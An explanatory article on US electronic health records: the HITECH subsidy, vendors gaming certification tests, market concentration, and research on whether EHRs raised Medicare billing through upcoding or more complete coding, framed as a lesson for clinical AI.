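# What Electronic Health Records Show About Whose Interests Clinical AI Will Serve

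## Who buys, uses and pays for medical record software

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that stores patients' records. Clinicians use it to write notes, order tests and drugs, and generate the data for bills. American hospitals and clinics bought most of their EHRs after 2009, when Congress approved a large subsidy for buying them. The clinicians who would use the systems rarely chose them, and patients had almost no say.

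A doctor has the EHR open for most of a consultation. Before the patient sits down, it shows the patient's known problems, current drugs, recent test results and the last clinician's note. During the visit, the doctor types notes, fills in a template, or has an AI scribe record the conversation and draft the note. The doctor also orders tests and prescriptions from the same screen. *EHRs, iPatients, and Clinician Well-Being* (Ho, Dulas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an order used to be a quick spoken instruction and is now a time-consuming electronic task. At the end, the doctor attaches diagnosis codes, chooses a billing level for the visit and signs the note.

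Much of what an EHR does is plainly better than paper. Typed prescriptions are legible, and the software can check a new drug against the patient's allergies and other drugs before the prescription reaches a pharmacist. An emergency doctor in another town can read the same test results if the two systems exchange data, though Ho and colleagues warn that the record of a newly prescribed drug can fail to transfer between systems, even within one organisation. Complaints about EHRs are usually about what else came with these gains and who paid for it, and seldom argue for going back to paper.

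### The five parties

The purchaser is the organisation that chooses and pays for the software, usually a hospital, health system or government body. The user is the clinician who works in the software. The patient is the person the record describes. The vendor makes and sells the software. The payer is the insurer or public programme that pays for the care. It may never open the EHR, but its conditions for payment determine much of what clinicians type there.

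A doctor who owns a small practice both buys and uses the software, and will soon notice if it was a bad purchase. In a large health system, different people buy and use it. Ho and colleagues write that many EHRs were designed with minimal input from clinicians or patients, and that large systems keep buying from the top few vendors without giving employees a say in how to customise the product. The two biggest vendors' share of the hospital market rose from 34% in 2012 to 56% in 2021. Over roughly the same years, EHRs scored in the bottom 9% for usability in one comparison across industries, and Ho and colleagues think the criticism has had little effect on the vendors. One would expect this when the dissatisfied users aren't the buyers, although it doesn't prove that this separation is the cause.

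### From a conversation to a price

For example, a 70-year-old woman whose type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure are under control sees her usual doctor for a check-up. Her insurer is Medicare, the US public programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. The doctor asks how she has been, reviews her blood pressure readings, orders one blood test and renews two prescriptions.

Traditional Medicare pays clinicians by fee-for-service, a payment for each visit or procedure. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains that each service has its own code, which clinicians use to bill for it. An office visit has several codes, one for each visit level, and the level sets the price. The doctor may choose the level based on either the total time spent on the patient that day or the difficulty of the medical decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) writes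 the rules for judging difficulty, which the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *Evaluation and Management Guidelines* (2026) reprint.

Those rules have three elements: the problems the doctor addressed, the information the doctor reviewed, and the risk in the decisions about treatment. A visit qualifies for a level when two of the three reach it. The woman's two stable chronic illnesses make her problems "moderate", and the AMA lists managing prescription drugs as an example of moderate risk. The visit is therefore moderate, and the single blood test doesn't change its level.

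The Medicare payments below are national averages for established patients. They come from *Comparison 2025 vs 2026 Office Based Medicare Payments* (2025), which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) compiled from government figures.

| Code | Difficulty of decisions | Medicare price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 99212 | Straightforward | $59.45 |
| 99213 | Low | $95.19 |
| 99214 | Moderate | $135.61 |
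| 99215 | High | $192.39 |

Medicare sets the price of each service by assigning it a relative value and multiplying that by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. For most clinicians, the conversion factor is $33.40 in 2026, according to *Physician and other health professional services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. A moderate visit has a relative value of 4.06, so its price is about $135.60.

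If the doctor instead writes that a cardiologist looks after the woman's blood pressure, and adds no assessment of it, the visit is billed differently. Under the AMA rules, noting that somebody else is managing a problem doesn't count as addressing it. She now has one stable chronic illness for billing purposes, so the visit drops to "low" and the price falls by $40.42. The consultation may have felt the same to her. Her own share of the bill, normally a fifth, falls by about $8.

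A single word in the note can also change the level of a visit. Under the AMA's definitions, a patient who has not reached the treatment goal is not "stable", even if nothing has changed for years and she feels well. One poorly controlled chronic illness is enough on its own for the moderate column. So when a doctor sees a patient with one disease and prescribes for it, the visit may be low or moderate depending on whether the note describes somewhat high blood pressure as stable or as above goal. "Above goal" is both the more expensive description and the more accurate one, which is partly why the subject is hard to moralise about.

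The note therefore serves both the next clinician, who wants to know what happened and what to do about it, and the payer, who wants grounds for the price. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out its requirements as a payer in *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026). The record must support the level on the claim, and the volume of documentation must not decide that level. CMS also allows a billing specialist to review the note and help choose the codes before the claim is submitted.

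Until 2021, the number of items a doctor recorded from the patient's history and physical examination helped set the billing level of an office visit, so a longer note could support a higher price. An expert workgroup did away with this counting, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). Doctors still record a history and an examination where the patient needs them, but extra items no longer raise the level. The incentive to record more has moved to the parts of the note that cover which problems the doctor addressed, which results they looked at and what they considered prescribing.

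Medicare pays about $40 more for a visit recorded as moderate than for one recorded as low, so a doctor who records a thousand visits a year at the higher level brings in about $40,000 more. Private insurers generally pay better. MedPAC puts the rates of one common type of private plan at 147% of Medicare's on average in 2024, and if that ratio held for office visits, the gap between the two levels would be nearer $60. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that Medicare's rates for most physicians will fall by an average of 2.31% in 2027, mainly because a temporary increase runs out. Medicare will still pay more for a moderate visit than for a low one.

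Who gets the $40,000 depends on who employs the doctor. In a doctor's own practice, it is the doctor's income. In a health system, it goes to the employer, which also buys the EHR, and MedPAC notes that the pay of many employed physicians may not depend directly on these fees. In that case, the employer has a strong interest in notes that support billing at the right level or a higher one, while the doctor writing them may mostly want to finish work.

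### From a hospital stay to a price

Medicare pays for most hospital stays differently. Suppose a man comes in with pneumonia and stays five days. Doctors and nurses fill his record with notes, results and orders. After he leaves, medical coders read the record and list one principal diagnosis (the main reason he needed the hospital), up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures.

Medicare uses that list to assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that sets a fixed payment. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) describes the system in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. There were 346 basic groups, most of them split into two or three according to whether the patient also had a complication or accompanying illness and whether it was a major one, for a total of 772. Medicare has since cut the number to 768, according to HFMA's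 *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, a spreadsheet for hospital finance staff. Each group has a weight reflecting how costly such patients usually are, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate. The base rate was $6,753 for running costs plus $524 for buildings and equipment, before adjustments for local wages and other factors.

With a weight of 1.0, the hospital would get $7,277. If the record also showed acute respiratory failure, and this moved the man into a group with a weight of 1.5, the hospital would get about $10,900. These weights are round numbers for illustration, not Medicare's actual weights for pneumonia, but adding one diagnosis to a real record can raise the payment for a stay by thousands of dollars.

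During the hospital stay, the incentives are almost the opposite of those in the office. The hospital usually gets no extra money for another blood test or a sixth day. Medicare pays more only for extraordinarily costly stays, and then covers 80% of the cost above a high threshold. The hospital therefore gains financially by spending little on the man's care and recording his conditions in full. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), an overview from a health policy centre in Arkansas, explains that fixed payment moves the financial risk of long stays from Medicare to hospitals, and that reliance on codes leaves Medicare open to upcoding, which means billing a higher code than the patient's condition or care justifies.

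Doctors in a hurry leave real conditions out of the record. When a hospital starts to capture them, this "complete coding" is honest, but it raises the hospital's bills in the same way as upcoding. It is very hard to tell the two apart without seeing the patient, or at least the full chart.

### Fixed budgets

Some hospitals and clinics work under neither arrangement and instead get a fixed budget for the year to care for their patients. If the woman with diabetes went to such a clinic, it would earn no more by recording her visit as moderate rather than low. A further test would add to the clinic's costs, whereas under fee-for-service it might bring in revenue.

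A fixed budget removes one reason for the purchaser to want a different note from the one the clinician would write unprompted, but other reasons remain. A manager with a fixed budget gains when each doctor sees more patients or does less for each of them. A ministry may want statistics that somebody has to enter. Where next year's budget depends on this year's recorded activity or severity, codes still bring in money, but later. Fixed budgets are a useful comparison because they weaken the link between the note and the money, though they don't make everyone's interests the same.

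### Which wants the software meets

The hospital that buys medical record software, the doctor who uses it and the patient whose care it records can want different things from it, all of them reasonable. The hospital wants revenue and no trouble with auditors. The doctor wants a short note and few clicks. A patient with diabetes wants the doctor to look at her and the record to be accurate. Which of these wants does the deployed system meet?

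EHRs may be evidence about clinical AI, even though they are mostly not AI, because many of the hospitals that buy them will also buy clinical AI, often from the same vendors and under the same payment rules. Developers also build clinical AI on these records. *Beyond Prediction* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that administration, billing and regulation shaped the records more than clinical reasoning did.

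Four questions make the problem manageable for any one system:

1. Who chose it, and who paid?
2. What did somebody measure or reward? This may be a bill, a government target, or the number of charts that doctors finish by the evening.
3. Who bore the cost, in money, time or harm?
4. If the outcome later changed, what changed it?

The last question matters most. Answers to the first three can be used to construct a neat story in which the purchaser's interest explains everything, but such stories are easy to write afterwards. The evidence is stronger if a new payment rule, a different manager or a redesigned screen then changed the result while everything else stayed the same.

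The effects of EHRs can differ from what their designers intended. Ho and colleagues describe the early goals of EHRs as supporting patients and helping clinicians make decisions, with functions such as billing and prescribing added as the systems grew. Doctors could come to look at the screen instead of the patient without anyone at a vendor planning it. Similarly, the 2021 reform workgroup wanted less administrative burden, fewer audits and less unnecessary documentation, but its good intentions are not evidence that notes became shorter.

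Payment does not explain everything. If doctors at a clinic spend their evenings finishing notes, the reason may be that bills require the detail. But regulation may require it instead, or badly designed screens may make a two-minute task take six. The clinic may also have configured the software badly, or it may have too few nurses and assistants, so that doctors do clerical work that would be tedious in any program.

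Users can easily confuse these causes. A doctor who has to enter a second security code to prescribe an antibiotic may well blame the government, but Ho and colleagues point out that federal rules don't require this step for drugs that aren't controlled substances. In the case their commentary discusses, a clinic pays its doctors bonuses for completing charts efficiently, and one of them feels mechanised and cuts visits short to keep up. That doctor feels the pressure when using the software, although the bonus came from the clinic's administration.

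Comparisons can help separate the effects of software design, payment, local management and regulation. If clinicians using the same product write long notes where payment depends on the notes and short ones where budgets are fixed, the software's interface alone can't explain the difference. When two hospitals have the same vendor and the same payers but very different results, local management becomes the likelier explanation. A change that begins on the day a rule takes effect suggests that the rule caused it. The effect of staffing is harder to isolate because almost any software will look bad in a short-staffed clinic.

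## The 2009 US subsidy and what it bought

Before 2009, about one in ten American hospitals had an EHR. That year's economic stimulus law included the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs and make "meaningful use" of them.

The Act set aside $27 billion for these payments, according to *Early results from the hospital electronic health record incentive programs*. CEPR, a progressive think tank critical of the financial firms in health IT, gives a broader figure of $49 billion for promoting health IT and puts spending on subsidies at $30 billion by 2017. Acute care hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury, received $21 billion, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

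A doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare, or about $63,000 through Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Only doctors who started by 2012 could get the full Medicare amount. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who had not complied, by 1% at first and 3% in 2017.

The Act's stated goal was adoption, and adoption rose quickly. CEPR reports that the share of doctors' offices with at least a basic EHR rose from 17% in 2007 to 78% in 2013. By 2017, 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals had one.

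Some hospitals would have bought EHRs without the subsidy. To estimate how many, the health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim it with 851 that couldn't because they weren't short-term acute care hospitals. *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (University of Michigan, 2017) reports that adoption among eligible hospitals had been growing by 3.2 percentage points a year, and grew by 14.2 points a year once the payments began. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between these two increases, about eight points a year, is the estimated effect of the subsidy. It adds up to nearly 40 points over the five years from 2011 to 2015.

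The two groups were different kinds of hospital, and the ineligible ones had barely begun to adopt EHRs, so the eight points are an estimate. But it's hard to see what else would explain why growth in the eligible group more than quadrupled just as the subsidies began.

### From the government's list to the doctor's screen

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), a federal agency, listed the functions a record system had to have, and CMS, the Medicare agency, listed how hospitals and doctors had to use them.

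A vendor built the functions on ONC's list and submitted the product to an accredited laboratory for testing. If it passed, the vendor could sell it as certified. A hospital or practice bought a certified product, used it for a set period (90 days in the first year) and then declared that it had met CMS's targets. It received the money after this declaration, called attestation. *Early results* describes an easier route, mainly for hospitals where Medicaid made up at least 10% of patient volume. They could collect a payment for adopting, installing or upgrading a certified system before they had met the targets for using it.

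CMS raised the targets in three stages. The rules for ordering drugs and tests are typical:

| Stage | First year | Official aim | Target for electronic orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | Capture and share data | At least one drug order for more than 30% of patients who take any drug |
| 2 | 2014 | Improve clinical processes | More than 60% of drug orders, and 30% of laboratory and imaging orders |
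| 3 | 2017 (optional) | Improve outcomes | More than 60% of each |

In Stage 1, a doctor had to meet 15 core targets and another five chosen from a menu of ten. One core target, which was the same for eye surgeons and family doctors, was to record the smoking status of more than half of patients aged 13 and over. The doctor or an assistant had to pick from fixed categories, such as "former smoker" or "current some day smoker". A written note that the patient quit when her son was born was more informative, but it didn't count toward the target.

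Another target was for doctors to give patients a summary within three business days of more than half of their office visits. CMS counted a summary whether or not the patient read it or could understand it.

Most of the targets were percentages that certified software had to calculate. Clinicians therefore had to enter information where the software would count it, even if they had already written it elsewhere. Employed doctors could sign the subsidy over to their employers, and those who did still had to do the extra typing.

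Each requirement had a reasonable purpose. A practice that records smoking in a standard form can find its smokers and offer them help, and typed drug orders make automatic allergy checks possible. Together, though, the requirements were a burden, because a doctor had to meet 20 of them during visits that were no longer than before. CMS had no target for how much time this should take.

### What certification tested, and what it missed

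Certification showed that a product could perform listed tasks in a test. The evidence that the product was also safe and easy to use was much weaker, though a buyer might reasonably have taken certification as assurance of both.

ONC made some attempt to test ease of use. From its 2014 criteria onwards, it required vendors to follow a user-centred design process, which means studying what users need and testing the product on them during development. Vendors also had to publish the results of usability tests on eight functions. Healthcare IT News' *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually fail to meet certification standards* lists the eight, which include ordering, electronic prescribing and checks for drug interactions. But ONC set no pass mark, so a vendor could report that doctors struggled with the ordering screen and still be certified.

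Many vendors didn't do the testing properly either. In 2015, the usability researcher Raj Ratwani and colleagues examined the reports from 41 vendors. About a third hadn't stated which user-centred design process they followed, although certification required it. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* reports that 63% tested their software on fewer than the recommended 15 users, and 17% included no physicians in tests of systems that physicians would use. Two vendors included some of their own employees among the test users, according to HealthExec's *Few EHR vendors filing usability reports*.

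Ratwani's team thought this might be a major reason clinicians found EHRs hard to use. The study looked at vendors' paperwork, though, and didn't measure whether the badly tested products were worse. It does show that the laboratories and certifiers accepted reports that fell short of the government's rules.

Some vendors allegedly cheated on certification. In 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest EHR vendors, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. To be certified, a product had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. The test used 16 codes, and the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* alleges that eClinicalWorks typed those 16 directly into its software instead of building the function.

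The government also alleged that the software's automatic audit log didn't accurately record who did what and when. In some situations the software failed to record orders for scans reliably or to check for drug interactions. It also didn't meet the requirement to let customers move their data to another vendor's system. MedCity News (2017) adds that the company allegedly paid at least $392,000 in kickbacks to customers who promoted the product.

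The certifier had approved the product. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the suit and received about $30 million of the settlement as the whistleblower.

Greenway Health paid $57.25 million in 2019 over similar allegations about its product Prime Suite. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, Greenway altered its test-run software to make the product appear to handle a standard clinical vocabulary that it lacked. That vocabulary was meant to keep electronic prescriptions accurate and let systems exchange patient information.

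A second allegation against Greenway concerned the visit summaries. An earlier version of Prime Suite miscalculated the percentage of visits after which patients got one. The government alleged that Greenway knew about the error and left it alone so that its customers would keep receiving their subsidies. Numerous practices then declared that they had met the target when they hadn't. The error benefited Greenway and its customers, who may not have known about it, while taxpayers paid for summaries that some patients never got.

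Both companies settled without a trial or a court finding of liability. Greenway said its settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Healthcare Innovation, *Greenway Health Hit with $57M Fine to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*). eClinicalWorks said it had cooperated fully with an investigation centred on technical certification requirements (Healthcare Innovation, *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*). A third vendor, Practice Fusion, later settled allegations of false certification and more serious ones about payments from drug companies.

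Two or three settlements are too few to show how common cheating was, but they reveal a weakness in the test. A vendor that knew what the laboratory would check could design its software to pass those checks. Doctors would discover the gap when they prescribed a drug the test hadn't covered, after their practice had already bought the software.

### Why buyers stayed

Each settlement required the vendor to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software for free and transfer their data to a competitor without a penalty. A buyer would want these terms in any contract, but these customers got them only through a fraud case.

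A hospital that wants to replace its EHR must move years of records, retrain its staff, and rebuild its templates and its connections to laboratories and pharmacies, all while risking disruption to its billing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports on a survey by the market research firm KLAS of customers of Oracle Health, the second-largest hospital EHR vendor. In the survey, 30% said that Oracle was not part of their long-term plans, and another 35% said that they might leave or that they wanted to but couldn't.

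Hospitals do sometimes switch EHR vendors. Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, and nearly all the small health systems that dropped it chose Epic, the market leader. But they had few alternatives. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* found that only five vendors won any new hospital purchase that year.

At the end of 2025, Epic had 43.7% of the acute care hospital EHR market and 56.9% of hospital beds. Oracle had 21.9% of the market and Meditech had 14.7%. The top two together had about 66%, compared with the 56% that Ho and colleagues give for 2021. US competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The squared shares of the five largest hospital EHR vendors alone add up to about 2,670.

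CEPR blames HITECH for much of this, arguing that its deadlines caused a "rush to adopt" that favoured established vendors with a product ready to sell. This is plausible, but Epic has kept gaining customers long after the deadlines passed, so the subsidy can't be the whole explanation.

Data exchange probably matters too. HITECH was supposed to make systems share records, but CEPR notes that it had no penalties for adopting systems that couldn't. In 2023, only 43% of hospitals routinely sent patient information out and also found, received and integrated information from outside. Hospital leaders told KLAS that they chose Epic partly to exchange data easily with regional partners. Each hospital that joins Epic gives its neighbours a stronger reason to choose it too.

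Contracts also weakened the buyer's position. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how vendors used "hold harmless" clauses to avoid liability for errors linked to their software, sometimes including faults they knew about. Vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should catch the software's mistakes before they affected a patient. If a screen displayed the wrong dose and a doctor prescribed it, the hospital and the doctor could bear the legal cost of a fault that only the vendor could repair.

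Other clauses made faults harder to discuss. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* reports that many leading vendors restricted the publication of screenshots, which they regarded as their intellectual property. The head of clinical computing at one large academic hospital said that its vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication, and that the hospital couldn't share the vendor's document setting out the limits. A doctor who found a confusing drug menu might therefore have been unable to show it to doctors at other hospitals with the same menu. Buyers also had less information for comparing products.

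Congress banned these gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, after nearly every hospital had chosen a system. ONC's detailed rules followed in 2020. To keep its certification, a vendor may not stop people from discussing the usability, security or safety of its product, or enforce gag clauses in older contracts. It must generally let them share screenshots, though it can forbid them to alter the images. The ban does not cover hold-harmless clauses, which buyers still have to negotiate for themselves.

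### Whose wants the list reflected

The purchaser's interest doesn't explain the original list of requirements very well. CMS's draft of Stage 1 required software that could submit claims electronically and check patients' insurance, which any hospital finance department would want. CMS dropped both requirements from the final version, but hospitals wanted good billing software and bought it anyway.

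The list mostly reflected what federal officials and health policy experts thought a modern health system needed, including standardised data, quality statistics, safer prescribing and reports to public health agencies. Much of this was meant to benefit patients, and some of it probably did. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2013 that ordering a drug electronically in hospital cut the likelihood of an error in that order by 48%, though they couldn't tell how much harm this prevented. In 2018, Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found that hospitals with more EHR functions had slightly higher death rates at the start, but that death rates fell as hospitals added functions and gained experience with them. Neither finding comes from a randomised trial, and hospitals that add functions may be improving in other ways too, but both are some evidence that the programme wasn't a pure waste.

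Patients also gained some access to their own information, which grew into a legal right to read their notes. Clinicians did worst. They got safety checks and legible records, but they most often wanted a system that was quick to use, and for that the list required only running tests and publishing the results.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, issued in October 2026, removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the projected savings for developers at $1.55 billion. The rule also ends most disclosure requirements for predictive models. It revises several duties that vendors must meet to stay certified, but ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) does not list the gag-clause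 ban among them.

ONC had originally proposed to remove 34 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), describes why it scaled back the plan. Hospitals and doctors objected that vendors might drop the privacy features to save money and leave buyers to check for them. Small and rural providers worried most, because they had the least power to demand such features in a contract. Certification gives them some of the protections that a large health system can negotiate for itself. The vendors' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations.

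The proposal would also have removed the usability requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports the government's reasons as being that vendors had widely adopted the underlying practices, few people used the published reports, and the requirement was no longer worth its administrative cost. ONC kept the requirement in the final rule but weakened it. According to Gayed, vendors will no longer have to run formal usability tests on their finished products for certification, and can instead attest that they have met the requirement.

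## Hospital bills after electronic records

Supporters of the 2009 subsidy expected EHRs to cut the cost of care, but by 2012 the government was worried that EHRs were raising it. That year, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and the attorney general, Eric Holder, warned hospitals against submitting false documentation to increase their payments. *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?*, an early conference paper by Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, describes the suspicion behind the warning, which was that EHRs let doctors make patients look sicker than they were by ticking a row of boxes or pasting one patient's examination into another's chart.

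But EHRs could also raise bills honestly, through complete coding, and researchers have argued for more than a decade about which explanation is right.

### How software makes a diagnosis cheaper to bill

Suppose the man with pneumonia really did have acute respiratory failure on his first night. With paper records, that diagnosis could easily get lost before it reached the bill. The night doctor wrote it in one note, and it appeared in later notes only if other doctors looked back and repeated it. After he went home, one of the doctors dictated a discharge summary from those notes, and a coder worked mainly from the summary. Medicare also requires evidence for each secondary diagnosis, such as a test result, and a coder who couldn't find any had to leave the diagnosis out.

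Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, a working paper they have since revised several times, describe how an EHR changes this. When the man arrives, a window lists the diagnoses from his earlier visits. The doctor picks the ones that apply and adds new ones from a pop-up list. The doctor can copy text from one day's note to the next, so a condition recorded on Monday is still in the chart on Friday. Prompts show the doctor what documentation a diagnosis needs, and ready-made sets of orders include tests that may uncover related conditions. Finally, the coder enters the codes into "grouper" software, which finds the highest-paying DRG they allow. Hospitals had groupers long before most of them had EHRs.

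All of these functions can make a record more accurate, but most can also make it less accurate. The list of old diagnoses may remind a doctor about the man's diabetes, but it may also lead the doctor to record a kidney problem that cleared up last year. Copying yesterday's note saves typing but also copies any mistakes in it. Some systems came with macros that could document a set of checks with one click, whether or not the doctor had done them all.

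According to Ganju and colleagues, Medicare paid an average of $4,865 in 2012 for a hospital stay with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, if the patient had no recorded complication. It paid about $7,900 if there was a major one.

Hospitals could upcode without this software. Gowrisankaran and colleagues repeat a story that a trainee doctor told the economist Leemore Dafny. Coding staff had asked the trainee to replace "urinary tract infection" with "septicemia", a far more serious diagnosis, because the hospital was "underpaid" and needed the money to treat uninsured people.

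### Comparing hospitals with and without the software

In a 2014 study, Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals that had recently adopted EHRs with similar hospitals that hadn't, tracking changes in the recorded severity of patients' conditions and in Medicare payments (Newman, 2014, *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds*). Billing increased at essentially the same rate in both groups. The same was true of the hospitals with the most reason to use the software to raise revenue: for-profit hospitals, hospitals in competitive markets and hospitals with many Medicare patients.

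Adler-Milstein concluded that the known frauds were individual cases and that hospitals weren't committing fraud systematically. But if the result is right, adopters' bills didn't increase, which counts equally against the view that EHRs made coding more complete, since more complete coding should have raised bills too.

*Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) found that reimbursements rose after hospitals adopted computerised order entry, the part of the EHR in which doctors order drugs and tests. The software could also fill charts with default templates and copied data. Hospitals that adopted it reported significantly more complex Medicare patients, as measured by the patients' average DRG weight (the case mix index). The paper estimates that this cost Medicare about $1 billion a year.

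Their conference paper reports smaller numbers. It covers 2,320 hospitals from 2004 to 2012 and compares each hospital before and after adoption, allowing for national trends. The index rose by 0.004 from an average of about 1.4, or roughly 0.3%. That is about $34 a stay, or some $380 million a year across Medicare. The effect was larger at for-profit hospitals. The Fox School of Business (2017), where two of the researchers worked, later gave a higher estimate of $217,745 per hospital per year, and nearly $370,000 at for-profit hospitals.

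Two checks suggest that the increase came from how doctors and coders documented patients. If hospitals with better software had attracted sicker patients, neighbouring hospitals should have been left with healthier ones, but their case mix didn't fall. The team also found no such effect from adopting a clinical data repository, which stores results but doesn't help anyone write a note. These checks can't show whether the documentation was false, and according to the conference paper, better record-keeping could also raise a hospital's claims.

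### The 2007 payment reform as a test

Gowrisankaran and colleagues used a change in Medicare's rules to try to separate the two explanations. Until October 2007, a chronic disease was often enough to put a hospital stay in a higher-paying group. Medicare then began to require, in most cases, a new acute illness or an acute flare-up of a chronic one. Of 2006 admissions, 77.7% had a qualifying complication under the old criteria, and 40.3% would have had one under the new criteria.

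The reform made the high codes harder to document. If EHRs make documentation easier, use of these codes should have fallen less at hospitals that already had EHRs than at hospitals still on paper. The June 2022 version of the study compares 1,522 hospitals that had adopted EHRs by 2006 with 256 that still hadn't by the end of 2009. The two groups had used high codes about equally often before the reform. Afterwards, both used them far less often, but use fell less at the hospitals with EHRs.

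In the latest version, Gowrisankaran and colleagues put the difference at 1.25 percentage points immediately after the reform, and found it only among patients who didn't have surgery. This fits the idea that EHRs reduce documentation work, because the complications that raise a payment are all medical conditions, such as pneumonia or kidney failure. Doctors on medical wards use the software all day to manage these conditions, while surgeons use it less.

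The researchers also tested whether hospitals used the high code more often when it paid more. Medicare changes DRG weights every year, so the gap in price between the high and low code widens for some illnesses and narrows for others. Before the reform, when the gap widened by one unit of weight (about $6,300), hospitals used the high code 0.63 percentage points more often. After the reform, hospitals no longer used the high code more often when the gap widened. This is some evidence against upcoding in the later period, since a hospital that invents complications should invent more of them where they pay most. The earlier pattern is harder to interpret, because an honest hospital might also put more effort into documenting illnesses where doing so earns more.

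One of the study's tests looked at "never events", preventable complications such as an infection from a urinary catheter. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain complications that patients acquired during their stay, so recording that an infection began in the hospital would now lose the hospital money. In the study's 2022 version, hospitals with EHRs nevertheless reported 16% to 34% more never events than the comparison group, mainly because they less often left it unclear whether the patient had arrived with the condition. A hospital that used its software only to raise bills wouldn't do this. But never events occurred in only about 0.25% of stays, so reporting them honestly cost hospitals little, and a hospital could do so while still exaggerating a diagnosis of respiratory failure.

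Gowrisankaran and colleagues have changed their conclusions from one version of the paper to the next. In December 2016, under the title *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?*, they found no significant effect of financial incentives on billing. By November 2019, they had found the effect of revenue before the reform, but still called their evidence as a whole "contrary to bill inflation". Their estimate of the extra high codes at hospitals with EHRs was 1.64 points in that version, 2.0 in 2022 and 1.25 in the latest. The latest abstract doesn't mention never events, and its claim is weaker than the earlier ones and easier to defend. They write that hospitals seem to base their coding less on revenue since the reform, and offer a model as "one coherent way" to reconcile the findings.

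The 2022 version estimated that Medicare would pay an extra $1.03 billion a year if every hospital behaved like the early adopters. Ganju and colleagues published almost the same estimate, which they describe as the cost of overstated complexity. The match is partly coincidence, because the methods differ and the latest version's smaller effect would presumably lower the figure. Still, the two teams disagree much less about the size of the increase than about whether patients had the recorded conditions.

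### Why the results differ

The studies cover different periods, which could help explain why Adler-Milstein and Jha found no effect among recent adopters. The hospitals in the 2007 test had bought their EHRs before there was a subsidy, perhaps in some cases because they expected to bill better with them. Many later adopters bought because the government was paying, and may have been slower to use the software for coding.

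The researchers also examined different software functions. Ganju and colleagues found an effect for order entry and none for data storage. Gowrisankaran and colleagues counted a hospital as an adopter if it had either order entry or decision support, the prompts that guide diagnosis and treatment. A broader definition of an EHR will include some hospitals whose software does little for coding, which will reduce the measured effect.

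The 256 hospitals without EHRs in the 2007 test were also smaller, with 111 beds on average against 264 at the adopters, and few of them taught medical students. Small hospitals may have coped worse with the new rules for reasons unrelated to software. Ganju and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing each hospital with its own past, but a hospital that installs order entry may hire more coders in the same year.

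An effect of 0.3% is also easy to miss. If every hospital's bills are rising, two groups can look identical even though one group's bills are rising very slightly faster. The setting also matters. Gowrisankaran and colleagues note that Geruso and Layton found no significant effect on coding when they studied private Medicare plans and EHRs in doctors' offices.

More claims data probably won't show whether the extra codes were accurate. Joiner and Lin (2025) point out in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* that false coding and more complete coding leave similar patterns in claims. Telling them apart requires comparing the bills with patients' charts.

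### What Medicare's auditors found

Medicare already paid private firms to make that comparison. Under its Recovery Audit Program, the firms review paid claims for mistakes. CMS ran a pilot from March 2005 to March 2008, at first in California, Florida and New York and later in three more states, and the programme went national in 2010. Hospitals can appeal the findings, and the firms earn a commission of 9% to 12.5% of the improper payments they identify, according to Ganju and colleagues.

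In the pilot, auditors reviewed $317 billion of claims and found $1.03 billion in improper payments, all but $38 million of it overpayments, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Audit Recovery Program Has Recovered $700M in Overpayments to Providers*. The programme cost about 20 cents per dollar. Wrong codes accounted for only about a quarter of the corrections. The auditors also looked for other problems, such as treatment Medicare considered unnecessary.

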